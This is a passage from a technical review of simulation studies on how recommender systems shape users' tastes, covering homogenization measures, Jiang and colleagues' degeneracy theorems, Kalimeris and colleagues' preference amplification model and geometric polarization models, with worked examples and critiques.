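They compared eight algorithms. ItemKNN recommends items that often occur alongside those a user has already consumed. BPR and NeuMF build on matrix factorization, while NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL use the network of links between users and items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 add information such as users' ages and items' categories. The Amazon "items" appear to be product categories, such as coffee and electrical outlets, and the Last.fm items are artists.

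The table shows how the results after 24 months change as η rises from 0 to 1. A lower individual Gini coefficient means users spread their consumption more evenly across the items they have consumed.

| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini coefficient | Changes little; falls steadily under some algorithms, and peaks slightly at middling η under others | Falls sharply under all eight, most under ItemKNN |
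| Collective Gini coefficient | Generally rises; from 0.71 to 0.95 under SpectralCF | Changes little; often highest at middling η |
| Average Jaccard index between users | More than doubles under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | Rises by at most about 15%; falls slightly under ItemKNN |

An algorithm rarely produces both a large increase in individual variety and a strong concentration of demand on popular items. On Amazon, the three algorithms that concentrated demand most did the least to increase individual variety. On Last.fm, ItemKNN increased both individual and collective diversity.

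Consumption can also become more even without people discovering new items. Under SpectralCF, the most popular Last.fm artists gained almost no new listeners, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that people were redistributing their listening among artists they already played. People can also discover new items without changing their individual Gini coefficients, which stay at 0 for every shopper in the drinks example.

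Much of the concentration in the Amazon results may have been present before the feedback loop began. The three algorithms that later concentrated demand most already had the narrowest recommendations in the initial test. SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the items, or about 25 of 1,448. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%, compared with 39% to 71% for the other five algorithms. If everyone follows a recommender that offers only about 25 items in total, demand will concentrate even if the recommender never retrains. Runs without retraining would show how much the loop adds, but Barlacchi and colleagues report none.

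### Variety across adoption rates and over time

Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked each adoption rate over the 24 months. The individual Gini coefficient rose month after month at every rate and on both datasets, meaning that individual consumption became less even. The coefficient started lower at higher adoption rates, but it still rose. They conclude that the gains in individual variety are illusory and that the paradox comes largely from comparing adoption rates at a single date.

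This conclusion goes too far, because the two comparisons measure different things. Suppose a listener's coefficient would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 without recommendations and from 0.3 to 0.5 with them. The listener's consumption becomes less even in both cases, but it is more even with recommendations at every date. Measuring a recommender's effect requires comparing consumption with and without it over an equivalent period, as Fleder and Hosanagar did. The trend over time shows only that people who receive recommendations do not keep diversifying.

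The trend also does not establish that the recommender narrows consumption. The increase occurs even at an adoption rate of 0, when nobody follows a recommendation, so something else must be able to produce it. One possible cause is the measure itself, which is calculated from accumulated consumption. For example, someone who habitually makes half their purchases coffee and a tenth each of five other products has a coefficient of 0 after two purchases, whichever products those are. After ten purchases in exactly those proportions, the coefficient is 0.33, although their habits have not changed.

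The study supports the earlier finding that recommenders often concentrate demand on popular items, but its Last.fm results show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. It also corrects the impression, left by Barlacchi and colleagues' own 2025 study, that individual variety keeps growing as the loop continues. That study used only Amazon data. It found that full adoption lowered the individual Gini coefficient by between 11% and 35%, depending on the algorithm, and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. Heavy and medium buyers accounted for most of this change, while light buyers' variety hardly changed.

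The 2026 study found only mild changes on Amazon. It used the same data source but a different selection of users, a partly different set of algorithms and a different training window, so the reason for the smaller effect is unclear.

### What users would have chosen by themselves

The effect of η depends on what recommendations replace. Suppose a share a of recommended choices are new to the user, compared with a share b of independent choices. The overall share of new choices is

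ηa + (1 − η)b

With a = 30% and η = 0.5, a recommender raises the share of new choices from 20% to 25% for a cautious user (b = 20%) but lowers it from 50% to 40% for an adventurous user (b = 50%). Whether higher adoption increases variety therefore depends on both b and the recommender.

In the 2026 study, b comes mainly from the 40–40–20 candidate set, whose proportions stay fixed while its items change from month to month, and from the utility formula

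V_ui = c_u + G_u log(1 + s_i) + λ/(1 + s_i) + ξ_ui

Here c_u is the user's average number of interactions, G_u is the user's individual Gini coefficient, s_i is the item's total consumption, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and ξ_ui is random noise. The first term is the same for every item, so it cancels out of the softmax probabilities. The other terms depend on the item's popularity or on chance, and none represents how much the user likes the item. The user's taste affects independent choices only through the past favourites in the candidate set.

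The formula also contains its own feedback loop. As a user's consumption becomes less even, G_u rises and popular items attract the user more strongly. Together with the constant supply of past favourites, this could make consumption less even without any recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the rule as a null model, more realistic than pure popularity and less arbitrary than random choice. The rule is reasonable for a baseline, but it largely determines the results at low η.

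In *Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems*, Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci (2020) simulated book choices using Amazon Kindle data, giving each user a limited set of books they already knew about. When the set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 books, the Gini coefficient of all choices fell under all five recommenders, and the differences between the recommenders shrank. The size of the set affected concentration more than the choice of recommender did.

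Surprisingly, recommending the books with the highest average ratings concentrated choices more than recommending the most popular ones. The simulated users chose by predicted rating, so they accepted highly rated suggestions more often. The order might have been reversed if they had cared more about popularity. Hazrati and Ricci later noted, in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, that nobody had shown that any of the choice models used in such simulations generated choices close to real ones.

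## One user whose interest grows with exposure

Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built their model around a rule for how a user's tastes change. The model has a single user, whose interest in an item rises or falls each time the recommender shows it. The studies of homogenization and diversity have no separate rule for changes in taste. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, count Jiang and colleagues' model among the earliest formal models of how a recommender and its users affect each other.

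### The update rule

The user's interest in item a at step t is a number μ_t(a), positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. At each step the recommender shows a few items, and the user considers each one separately. As in the two-item example, the user clicks with probability σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), and interest in the item then rises by δ after a click and falls by δ if the user doesn't click. In the full model, each item has its own δ, which may be negative. Interest in items that the recommender doesn't show stays the same. The user's response to one item also doesn't affect their interest in another, so watching football videos doesn't change their interest in rugby.

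The user gains δ with probability σ(μ) and loses it otherwise, so the average change per showing is

σ(μ)δ − (1 − σ(μ))δ = δ(2σ(μ) − 1)

With μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the chance of a click is 73.1%, and interest changes by an average of 0.01 × (1.462 − 1) = 0.0046 per showing. This change grows as clicks become more likely, and interest takes about 160 showings to go from 1 to 2.

| Interest μ | Chance of a click | Average change, δ = 0.01 | Average change, δ = −0.01 |
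|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | −0.0091 | +0.0091 |
| −1 | 26.9% | −0.0046 | +0.0046 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | +0.0046 | −0.0046 |
| 3 | 95.3% | +0.0091 | −0.0091 |

If δ is positive, zero is a tipping point. A user who likes the item tends to click, which makes them like it more, and a user who dislikes it tends to ignore it, which makes them dislike it more. Luck matters only near zero. With δ = 0.01, a user who starts at 0.1 has about a 16% chance of ending up permanently negative, compared with less than one in a million for a user who starts at 0.5.

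If δ is negative, the same formula pulls interest back toward zero from both sides. A click lowers interest, as if the user had had enough, and a non-click raises it. With δ = −0.01, interest eventually fluctuates around zero, staying within 0.2 of it about 95% of the time. The survey *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) restates only the positive version of the model, in which clicks raise interest.

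### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues call the user's interest weakly degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting point, even if it keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate if it also stays away. In symbols, with probability 1,

weak: lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

strong: lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞

as t goes to infinity. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3 and so on is weakly degenerate, because it passes every number eventually, but it isn't strongly degenerate, because it always returns to 0.

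To study the user separately from the recommender, they assume the system shows the same item at every step. They prove one theorem for each kind of degeneracy, and both theorems apply to many update rules besides the ±δ rule. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next change in interest is at most x when interest is μ, and let f̄(μ) be the average change.

The weak theorem requires F to be continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, which rules out a positive chance of no change at all. It also requires some level μ° such that

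F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°.

Interest is weakly degenerate if it always has some chance of rising when it is at or above μ° and some chance of falling when it is at or below μ°.

The proof uses the same reasoning that shows repeated coin tosses will eventually produce a hundred heads in a row. Within any range from −B to B, the chance of an outward step of at least some fixed size is at least some positive number ε. If n such steps in a row are enough to take interest out of the range, the probability of that run is at least εⁿ. The chance of avoiding such a run through k successive attempts is then at most (1 − εⁿ)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Interest therefore eventually leaves every such range.

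The strong theorem adds two conditions. No single change may exceed some fixed size c, and for some ε > 0,

f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently large μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently negative μ.

Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. The added conditions mean that, far from zero, the average change is always outward. Over t steps these average changes add up to at least εt, while the random variation around them, which is limited in size at each step, typically adds up to an amount that grows only like √t. Once interest is far enough out, it therefore has a better than even chance of never returning. If it does return, the weak theorem guarantees that it will leave again, with the same better than even chance of staying away, so with probability 1 it eventually leaves for good.

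A positive δ meets all these conditions. No change in μ exceeds δ, and when μ is above 1 or below −1, each change moves it away from zero by at least 0.46δ on average.

### Items that the strong theorem leaves out

In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues draw each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They write that, by the strong theorem, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is wrong for about half the items. When δ is negative, interest that is far from zero moves back toward zero on average, so the theorem doesn't apply, and interest keeps returning to zero however often the system shows the item.

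The weak theorem does apply to these items, which shows how little it establishes. At any level of interest, the user has some chance of ignoring the item, and when δ is negative, ignoring it raises interest. Interest will therefore pass any given number if the item is shown enough times. But with δ = −0.01, it reaches 1 only about once in 10^23 showings, on average.

The same is true of any process that keeps returning to its mean but has unbounded noise. Suppose a user's interest loses a tenth of its value at every step and then receives a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 0.1:

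μ_{t+1} = 0.9μ_t + shock

This interest stays within 0.45 of zero in 95% of steps and exceeds 1 in only about one step in 150,000. But a normal distribution has no upper limit, so a large enough shock will eventually carry the interest past any number, and a person with these stable tastes therefore meets the definition of weak degeneracy. Jiang and colleagues are right that interest degenerates under very mild conditions, but mild conditions are enough for weak degeneracy because it requires so little of the interest. Weak degeneracy is poor evidence that a recommender harms anyone. Strong degeneracy is better evidence, provided it happens within a realistic number of showings.

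### Five recommenders

The theorems don't say how fast interest runs away, and the speed depends on what the recommender shows. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user facing 100 items, with initial interests drawn at random between −1 and 1. The recommender showed five items per step for 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared five recommenders:

- Random shows five items chosen by chance.
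- Oracle knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five items with the highest μ.
- Optimal Oracle knows each item's δ and shows the five items with the highest δ.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, estimates each item's click rate and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the five highest draws.

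UCB and Thompson sampling are standard solutions to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it doesn't know. It has to balance exploring options it has hardly tried against exploiting the ones that have done well. Both methods assume that each item has a fixed click rate, but here the rate changes because each showing changes the user's interest.

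UCB begins by showing every item once. It then scores an item by

ĉ + √(2 log(1 + t log² t)/T)

where ĉ is the share of showings that led to a click and T is the number of showings. Suppose that at step 1,000 the user has clicked on item A in 60 of 100 showings and on item B in 8 of 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.46 = 1.06, and B scores 0.40 + 1.04 = 1.44, so UCB prefers B, about which it knows less. Thompson sampling draws each click rate from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are one plus the number of clicks and one plus the number of non-clicks. The draw for B exceeds the draw for A only about one time in twenty. Thompson sampling therefore explores much less than UCB in such cases.

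The speed of degeneracy was the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ divided by the number of steps. Degeneracy was by far the fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random.

The distribution of δ explains much of this order. The five largest of 100 random draws average about 0.0094, and the Optimal Oracle shows those five items at every step. The Oracle starts with the items the user likes best. Interest in those with a negative δ soon falls, and other well-liked items replace them until all five have a positive δ. The Oracle keeps the first such items it shows, however small their δ, so their average is only about 0.005. UCB and Thompson sampling spend some steps testing other items, and Random shows each item in only one step out of 20.

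Both UCB and Thompson sampling soon settled on five items, and the user's interest grew most in those same items, so the simulation produced both a filter bubble and an echo chamber. The Random recommender created no filter bubble, but the user's interests still drifted away from zero in both directions, staying between −3 and 3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether interest degenerates and that a recommender can only speed it up or slow it down. They propose continued random exploration and a growing pool of items to slow or prevent degeneration.

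The Optimal Oracle produces the fastest degeneracy in the comparison, but it does not maximize the user's long-term clicks, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does. It selects items without regard to whether the user likes them. About half the items with the highest δ start with a negative interest, which becomes more negative as the recommender keeps showing them. Jiang and colleagues' plots for the Optimal Oracle show interests running to extremes in both directions. In the long run, the user will click on only about half of what the Optimal Oracle shows, compared with nearly everything the Oracle shows. The Optimal Oracle is therefore a poor model of a company that pursues clicks. The distance measure does not reveal this problem because it counts growing dislike and growing liking equally.

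### The surfacing assumption

Jiang and colleagues argue that an exact model of the user, combined with always showing the top items, is the quickest path to degeneracy. The argument depends on what they call the surfacing assumption. They state it for a simpler, linear rule without chance,

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b

where each item has its own k and b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, it converges to that point. The assumption is that from some step onwards, the items whose interest is growing towards +∞ occupy the top places in the user's ranking, in order of their growth rates. The items the user likes best are then also the fastest growing, and a recommender that shows the favourites will drive interest up as fast as possible.

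If the recommender shows only the current favourites, an item that would eventually overtake them may never do so. Suppose the user's interest in item A starts at 1 and grows by 5% per showing, while interest in item B starts at 0.1 and grows by 10%. If the user sees both at every step, B overtakes A after 50 showings. But an Oracle with room for one item shows A at every step, so interest in B stays at 0.1.

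The gap between the Oracle and the Optimal Oracle in the simulation comes partly from this failure. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by adding random noise to the Oracle's ranking. The noise at first sped up degeneracy, because it sometimes raised a faster-growing item in the ranking, and that item then kept its place. Adding more noise slowed degeneracy again.

MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind is asking how Google helped turn the internet into an echo chamber* reported that the study's algorithms led to much faster degeneracy when they gave more priority to accuracy. That fits the comparison of the Oracle with UCB and Random, but a perfectly accurate Oracle led to degeneracy more slowly than a somewhat inaccurate one. A different model supports the broader link between exploitation and extreme preferences. Lankireddy and colleagues analyzed users whose preferences move towards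 whatever the system recommends, and found that algorithms that exploit more can polarize them.

### Can interest grow without limit?

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, doubt the update rule because it predicts unbounded interest in one kind of content, which they consider implausible. They also think it unlikely that real people would come to consume a single type of content with a probability close to one. They instead propose preference models based on psychological research, all of which keep preferences bounded.

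Jiang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note in an appendix that their results extend to interest confined to a bounded open interval, if degeneracy means that some continuous, monotonic rescaling of interest goes to infinity. For example, one could measure interest by the click probability p, which lies between 0 and 1. The rescaling log(p/(1 − p)) turns p back into μ, so p approaches 0 or 1 as μ grows without bound in either direction.

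Because the scale for interest is arbitrary, the remark resolves the complaint about infinite numbers, but not the one about behaviour, since the user still ends up clicking on the item practically every time. The remark also makes degeneracy depend on the choice of interval. An interest that rises from 0.50 and levels off towards 0.51 is degenerate if the interval is (0, 0.51), because a rescaling can map 0.51 to infinity, but it isn't if the interval is (0, 1).

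Rescaling also reveals a problem with the measured speeds. With δ = 0.01, an item that starts at μ = 1 and appears at every step reaches μ = 5 after about 490 steps, when the chance of a click is 99.3%. Over the remaining 4,500 steps, μ climbs to about 50, but the chance of a click can rise by only 0.7 percentage points. μ therefore covers nine-tenths of the distance after the user's behaviour has almost stopped changing. Comparing the first few hundred steps, or measuring click probabilities, would better show what users would experience.

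Unlimited growth also requires that the user never forgets. Suppose every interest shrinks by 0.4% at each step, whether or not the system shows the item. With δ = 0.01, interest in an item shown at every step then levels off at about 1.8, where the user clicks 86% of the time. Interest in an item shown in one step out of 20, as under Random, fades to zero. A small amount of forgetting therefore prevents infinite growth and reverses the finding that even random recommendations lead to degeneracy. The choice of recommender would then determine whether interest grows at all, as well as how fast.

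Jiang and colleagues offer little evidence from real users that would help to choose between these rules. They tried their models on MovieLens data, but the results were inconclusive because they varied with the measure used to represent interest. Joseph Konstan, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota who has studied filter bubbles, told MIT Technology Review that he is always concerned about work limited to simulations, because people are complex.

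Even the sign of δ is uncertain. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, had 78 people rate the same 50 comics on a nine-point scale. Some saw the five genres in rotation, and others saw ten comics of one genre, then ten of the next. Among people who didn't read comics every day, the average rating for each genre was 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in rotation. Among daily readers, it was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher in blocks. The groups were small, and the ratings measure enjoyment over less than half an hour, so they aren't enough to estimate δ. But they suggest that repetition can make one person like something more and another like it less. If so, δ would have to depend on the user as well as the item.

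## Preference amplification in matrix factorization

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a click on one item doesn't affect the user's interest in any other. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook argue that this misses how real recommenders work. They modelled a matrix factorization recommender, which represents all of a user's tastes with a single vector. They proved that this vector grows longer at every step, which is preference amplification. The growth comes entirely from their rule for how the user reacts, which depends on the system's estimate of the user.

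### The recommender and the γ-sensitive user

Each item has a fixed vector x, which might describe a film's genre and length. The system keeps a vector u_t for the user, gives the item a score s = u_t · x, and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s). It then uses softmax selection to decide which item to show:

f_t(x) = exp(βs_x) / Σ exp(βs_x′)

Softmax selection here describes the recommender's choice, whereas in earlier models it described the user's. The system's sensitivity, β, corresponds to 1/τ in the earlier formula, so a higher β makes the system favour high-scoring items more strongly.

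The user likes the item (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the system corrects its vector by gradient descent, a standard way of reducing prediction error:

u_{t+1} = u_t + η(y − σ(s))x

where η is the learning rate. If the system predicted a 60% chance and the user likes the item, the vector moves by 0.4η times x. If the user doesn't like it, the vector moves by 0.6η times x in the opposite direction. Kalimeris and colleagues analyze the average of this update over the items the system might show and the reactions the user might have.

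The user's true probability of liking an item, π_t(x), differs from the prediction by an amount that depends on a drift function:

r(z) = K · z · exp(−z²)

With K ≈ 2.33, the function peaks at 1 when z is about 0.7. It then fades, because people with firm opinions supposedly change little. A user is γ-sensitive, for some γ between 0 and 1, if for every item at every step

π_t(x) − σ(s) = γ · α · r(s)

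where α is 1 − σ(s) for scores of zero or more and σ(s) for negative scores, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The table shows a user with γ = 0.5.

| Score | Predicted chance of liking | True chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 33.2% | 16.6% | −16.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 58.0% | +5.5 |
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 83.4% | +16.6 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% | +0.5 |
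| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% | under +0.01 |

In its summary of the research, Facebook understates the main assumption by calling it a slight inclination of users to reinforce their opinions. A gap of 17 points is not slight, and γ = 0.5 is in the middle of the range the team simulated.

The paper cites a model of political opinion as a precedent for the drift function. Sabin-Miller and Abrams (2020), in *When Pull Turns to Shove*, assume that a message close to a person's own view attracts them and a distant one repels them. They say the exact curve should ideally come from experimental data. Their curve depends on the distance between the message and the person's belief, whereas r depends on the system's score, so the precedent gives the drift function little support.

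### Why the vector grows at every step

Averaged over the user's reactions, y equals π_t(x), so the correction y − σ(s) averages γαr(s). The expected update is therefore

u_{t+1} = u_t + ηγ Σ f_t(x) · α · r(s) · x

Only drift changes the vector. In an ordinary learning system, updates also correct errors about what the user wants, but with a γ-sensitive user, there are no errors except those caused by drift. If γ were 0, the sum would be zero, and any starting vector would already describe the user perfectly.

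Since r(s) contains the score x · u_t, the update can also be written as

u_{t+1} = u_t + η Σ c_x (x · u_t) x, with c_x = γK · f_t(x) · α · exp(−s²)

A fixed point is a vector that the expected update leaves unchanged, so the sum must be zero there. The dot product of the sum with u_t is Σ c_x (x · u_t)², and because every c_x is positive, this is zero only if every item's score is zero. If the items' vectors span all the dimensions, as they will in any large and varied catalogue, every score is zero only when u_t = 0. Zero is therefore the only fixed point, and there the system predicts a 50% chance for every item.

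The length follows from the same sum:

‖u_{t+1}‖² = ‖u_t‖² + 2η Σ c_x (x · u_t)² + η² ‖Σ c_x (x · u_t) x‖²

Both added terms are positive unless u_t = 0, so a user vector that starts even slightly away from zero grows at every step and never settles at zero.

All items are scored against the same user vector, u, so one update can change all their scores. Suppose u = (0.7, 0), the catalogue contains item A at (1, 0) and item B at (0.6, 0.8), and γ = 0.5, β = 1 and η = 1. The scores are 0.70 for A and 0.42 for B. The system shows A 57% of the time and B 43%, and the expected update moves u to (0.84, 0.06). Both scores rise, to 0.84 and 0.55. A new item at (0, 1) would now score 0.06, but would have scored 0 before the update.

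The proof holds for any recommender that gives every item some chance of being shown, including one that picks at random, so it doesn't require softmax selection. As in Jiang and colleagues' theorems, the result therefore comes from the assumptions about the user, and the recommender affects only the speed and direction of the growth.

Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed open. With a constant learning rate, the vector grows without limit, because the c_x can't shrink to zero while the vector's length stays bounded, but growth can become extremely slow. If the catalogue is a single item of length 1, with γ = 0.5 and η = 1, the item's score takes about 50 steps to rise from 0.5 to 2, about 7,800 more to reach 3, and about 12 million more to reach 4. Growth slows less with a varied catalogue, because it contains items with lower scores, where drift is stronger. Still, as in Jiang and colleagues'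 model, growth can continue long after behaviour has almost stopped changing.

The paper also contains a lemma that every like and dislike grows stronger if the items' features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. This is false when there are more items than dimensions, as there normally are. One counterexample has three items spaced evenly around a circle, scaled to meet the lemma's condition, with scores of 0.01, 0.70 and −0.71. With the same parameters as before, one step changes the scores to −0.01, 0.77 and −0.76, so the strong opinions grow stronger but the faint like becomes a faint dislike. This error does not affect the proof of growing length.

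### Simulations with synthetic and real items

Kalimeris and colleagues simulated the expected update with 15 dimensions and η = 1. They generated two catalogues of 100,000 items. In the uniform catalogue, each of an item's 15 features was a random number between −1 and 1. In the mixed catalogue, 99% of the items had features between −1 and 0.8, and the remaining 1% had all 15 features between 0.8 and 1. The rare items represented problematic content, and 1% was an estimate of its share on real platforms. They ran each simulation for 200 steps and repeated it with ten different starting vectors for the user, with every coordinate between −0.3 and 0.3.

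They also ran 750-step simulations with 10,208 films from MovieLens and 982 songs from a Yahoo! dataset, using the 50 users with the most ratings in each dataset. They used the real ratings only to set the item vectors and the users' starting vectors. The simulated users reacted according to the γ rule, so these runs don't test whether real people drift.

The vector grew in every case. The average predicted chance of liking moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for items with negative scores. The system also eventually concentrated its recommendations on the 5% of items most similar to the starting vector. By Jiang and colleagues' definitions, the simulations produced both an echo chamber and a filter bubble.

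The team fixed γ at 0.5 and compared β values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A higher β concentrated recommendations faster. It also made the vector's length grow more slowly in the synthetic catalogues, but faster with the films and songs.

The drift function may explain this. A high β favours items with high scores, and drift is strongest at scores around 0.7 and almost absent above 2. If the best items already score well above 0.7, showing them more often slows the vector's growth, but if most scores are close to zero, doing so speeds it up. The vector can grow slowly while exposure narrows rapidly, so its length alone is a poor measure of how much a recommender restricts what people see.

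The tests with 5 to 60 dimensions fit this explanation. More dimensions slightly sped up growth in catalogues that weren't skewed in one direction. But in the mixed catalogue with a user who favoured the rare items, high-dimensional vectors hardly moved, because the rare items scored so high that they already received nearly all recommendations.

Kalimeris and colleagues fixed β at 1 and compared γ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Users with higher γ, meaning greater sensitivity, had faster-growing vectors, more extreme likes and dislikes, and narrower recommendations. They conclude that the extent of these effects is ultimately up to the user. But γ multiplies every update, so from the same start, the first step at γ = 0.8 is four times as long as at γ = 0.2. The model therefore assumes that sensitivity strengthens the effects, and the simulation can't establish how much real users contribute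 to them.

Averaging also hides much random variation. In another set of runs, the system showed 30 items per step and learned from the user's individual reactions, with η = 0.1. The vector still grew in all cases, but the narrowing of recommendations was less evident and varied widely between runs, depending on the starting vector. Amplification is therefore a more robust result than narrowing.

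### Ordinary items as a bridge to rare ones

Kalimeris and colleagues also studied users in the mixed catalogue whose starting vectors had only positive coordinates. These users like the rare items best because all of those items' features are high. Rare items' share of recommendations kept rising, even when the researchers cut these items from 1% of the catalogue to 0.75%, 0.5%, 0.25% and finally 0.1%. Recommendations first concentrated on ordinary items similar to the starting vector, which the paper calls a bridge, and then shifted to the rare items.

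This happens because softmax selection depends on differences between scores. If the user's vector doubles in length, those differences double too, which squares the ratio between any two items' chances of being shown. The table gives the rare items' share of recommendations at β = 1 for a user whose 15 coordinates are all equal.

| Value of each coordinate | Share of recommendations if rare items are 1% of the catalogue | Share if they are 0.1% |
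|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.45 | 85% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 80% |

Reducing the rare items' share of the catalogue to a tenth delays their rise, but a somewhat longer vector makes up for it.

The rare items hardly contribute to this lengthening at first. When each coordinate is 0.15, a rare item scores about 2, and at that score there is almost no drift. Even when rare items make up 1% of the catalogue, they account for only about 2% of the vector's initial growth. The rest comes from the user's reactions to ordinary items, both liked and disliked, whose scores are closer to zero.

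In a two-dimensional version of the simulation, the rare type makes up 10% of the items and differs from the rest only in having a second feature above 0.8. After 100 steps at β = 0.5, recommendations had concentrated on the boundary between the two types but had not yet crossed it effectively. At β = 2, they were already concentrating on the rare items.

Kalimeris and colleagues suggest that on a real platform, borderline items could introduce a user to more problematic content. The simulation mainly shows a change in exposure, and doesn't show ordinary items creating a taste for problematic ones. At a score of 2, the system already predicts an 88% chance that the user will like a rare item, before any amplification. The bridge therefore leads the system to content that this user would have liked from the start.

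The pattern could also arise if preferences never changed. If a system began with a short vector as its estimate of a fixed taste, the vector would lengthen as the system learned, and rare items matching that taste would gain in the same way. Kalimeris and colleagues call the ability to find relevant rare items generally positive, except when the items are harmful. They also tested ways to weaken the loop, including demotion and slower learning rates, and ran a field experiment on Facebook.

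### Does the system's estimate determine what the user likes?

Under the γ-sensitive rule, the user's true chance of liking an item depends only on the system's current score for it. Curmei and colleagues object that the estimated preference vector directly affects the true preferences, which may misrepresent the causal relationship between recommendations and preferences. Dean and colleagues restate the model in a common notation and describe the user's state as memoryless and determined by the predicted score. To fit the model into their framework, they have to treat the score as part of what the system sends to the user, although people don't normally see such scores.

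The model has odd consequences. If a platform loses a user's record and resets the vector to zero, the user by definition now has a 50% chance of liking every item. If a programming error reverses the vector's sign, an item the user had an 83% chance of liking becomes one they have a 17% chance of liking. The rule applies to every item at every step, including items the system has never shown. Lankireddy and colleagues summarize the model as one in which preferences gradually shift towards recommended items. This describes the motivation better than the equations, which contain no stored preference that could shift.

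Kalimeris and colleagues justify sensitivity by pointing out that the system would never stop adapting to a user who changed arbitrarily, so the two can reach equilibrium only if the user's behaviour has some connection to the recommender. They call sensitivity a bound on how far true preferences can deviate from the prediction, but their formula is an equality, and the proof depends on that. A bound would also allow a user with no deviation, whose vector would stay still, or one who deviates in the opposite direction.

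The score can be read more favourably as a stand-in for the user's current taste. On this reading, the system has already learned what the user likes, the user then reinforces those preferences a little, and the system catches up before the next step. This is reasonable if the system learns much faster than people change. Curmei and colleagues offer some indirect support, because in simulations of their own preference models the main patterns were the same whether the recommender estimated preferences or observed them directly. But the reading is less plausible for items that the system rarely shows, because it has little evidence to keep those estimates accurate. It also doesn't fit the synthetic runs, where the starting vector is random and the system has learned nothing yet.

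In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) note that much of the work on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict, assumes shifts without memory, as this model does. Their own model gives the user a separate preference vector that responds to the item shown. Lankireddy and colleagues also separate preferences from estimates. They found that under certain conditions the system can learn what users want even though it wrongly assumes their preferences are fixed.

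Weinsberg and Kalyanaraman, who worked on the 2021 model, later helped develop one with a different user. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, assume that the user's profile moves towards the items they consume, while an inherent profile u_0 pulls it back. With v the item consumed, a the strength of attraction and b the strength of the pull, the profile becomes the average of

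b · u_0 + a · v + (1 − a − b) · u_t

over the items the user might consume. Because the weights add up to 1, the profile can't grow without limit. Chee and colleagues prove that it has exactly one stationary point under any fixed recommendation policy, provided the item vectors are short enough. With the values they used for harmless films, a = 0.5 and b = 0.15, a user who consumed the same film at every step would settle at a profile made up of 77% that film and 23% the inherent profile. The recommender can still strengthen a taste considerably, but the pull towards u_0 stops the growth that Kalimeris and colleagues proved.

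## Preferences pulled toward liked content and pushed from disliked content

Another family of models keeps the preference vector at length one, so its direction can change but it cannot grow as it does in Kalimeris and colleagues' model. These models were first used to describe political opinion. They assume biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they agree with and away from content they disagree with. A population can then split into two opposed camps even if everyone sees the same content.

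The idea goes back to a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) recount in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* that people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence, because they accepted what supported their side and scrutinized the rest.

### A preference that turns

Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, expressed biased assimilation as a geometric rule. With p the user's preference and q the item, both of length one, seeing the item changes the preference to

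p + η(p · q)q

and the model then rescales the result to length one. Here η is the user's sensitivity to content, not the system's learning rate as in the previous model. Hązła and colleagues interpret the fixed length as a budget of importance, so a user who comes to care more about one topic must care less about others.

Suppose η = 1, the item is at (1, 0), and the user's preference is 60° away from it, at (0.5, 0.87). The dot product is 0.5, so the rule adds 0.5 times the item, which gives (1, 0.87). This vector is 41° from the item, and rescaling does not change its direction. A user at 120° has the preference (−0.5, 0.87) and a dot product of −0.5, so the rule moves the preference to (−1, 0.87), which is 139° from the item.

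Each showing multiplies the part of the preference along the item by 1 + η and leaves the rest unchanged, so the tangent of the angle between the preference and the item shrinks by the same factor.

| Starting angle | After 1 showing | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
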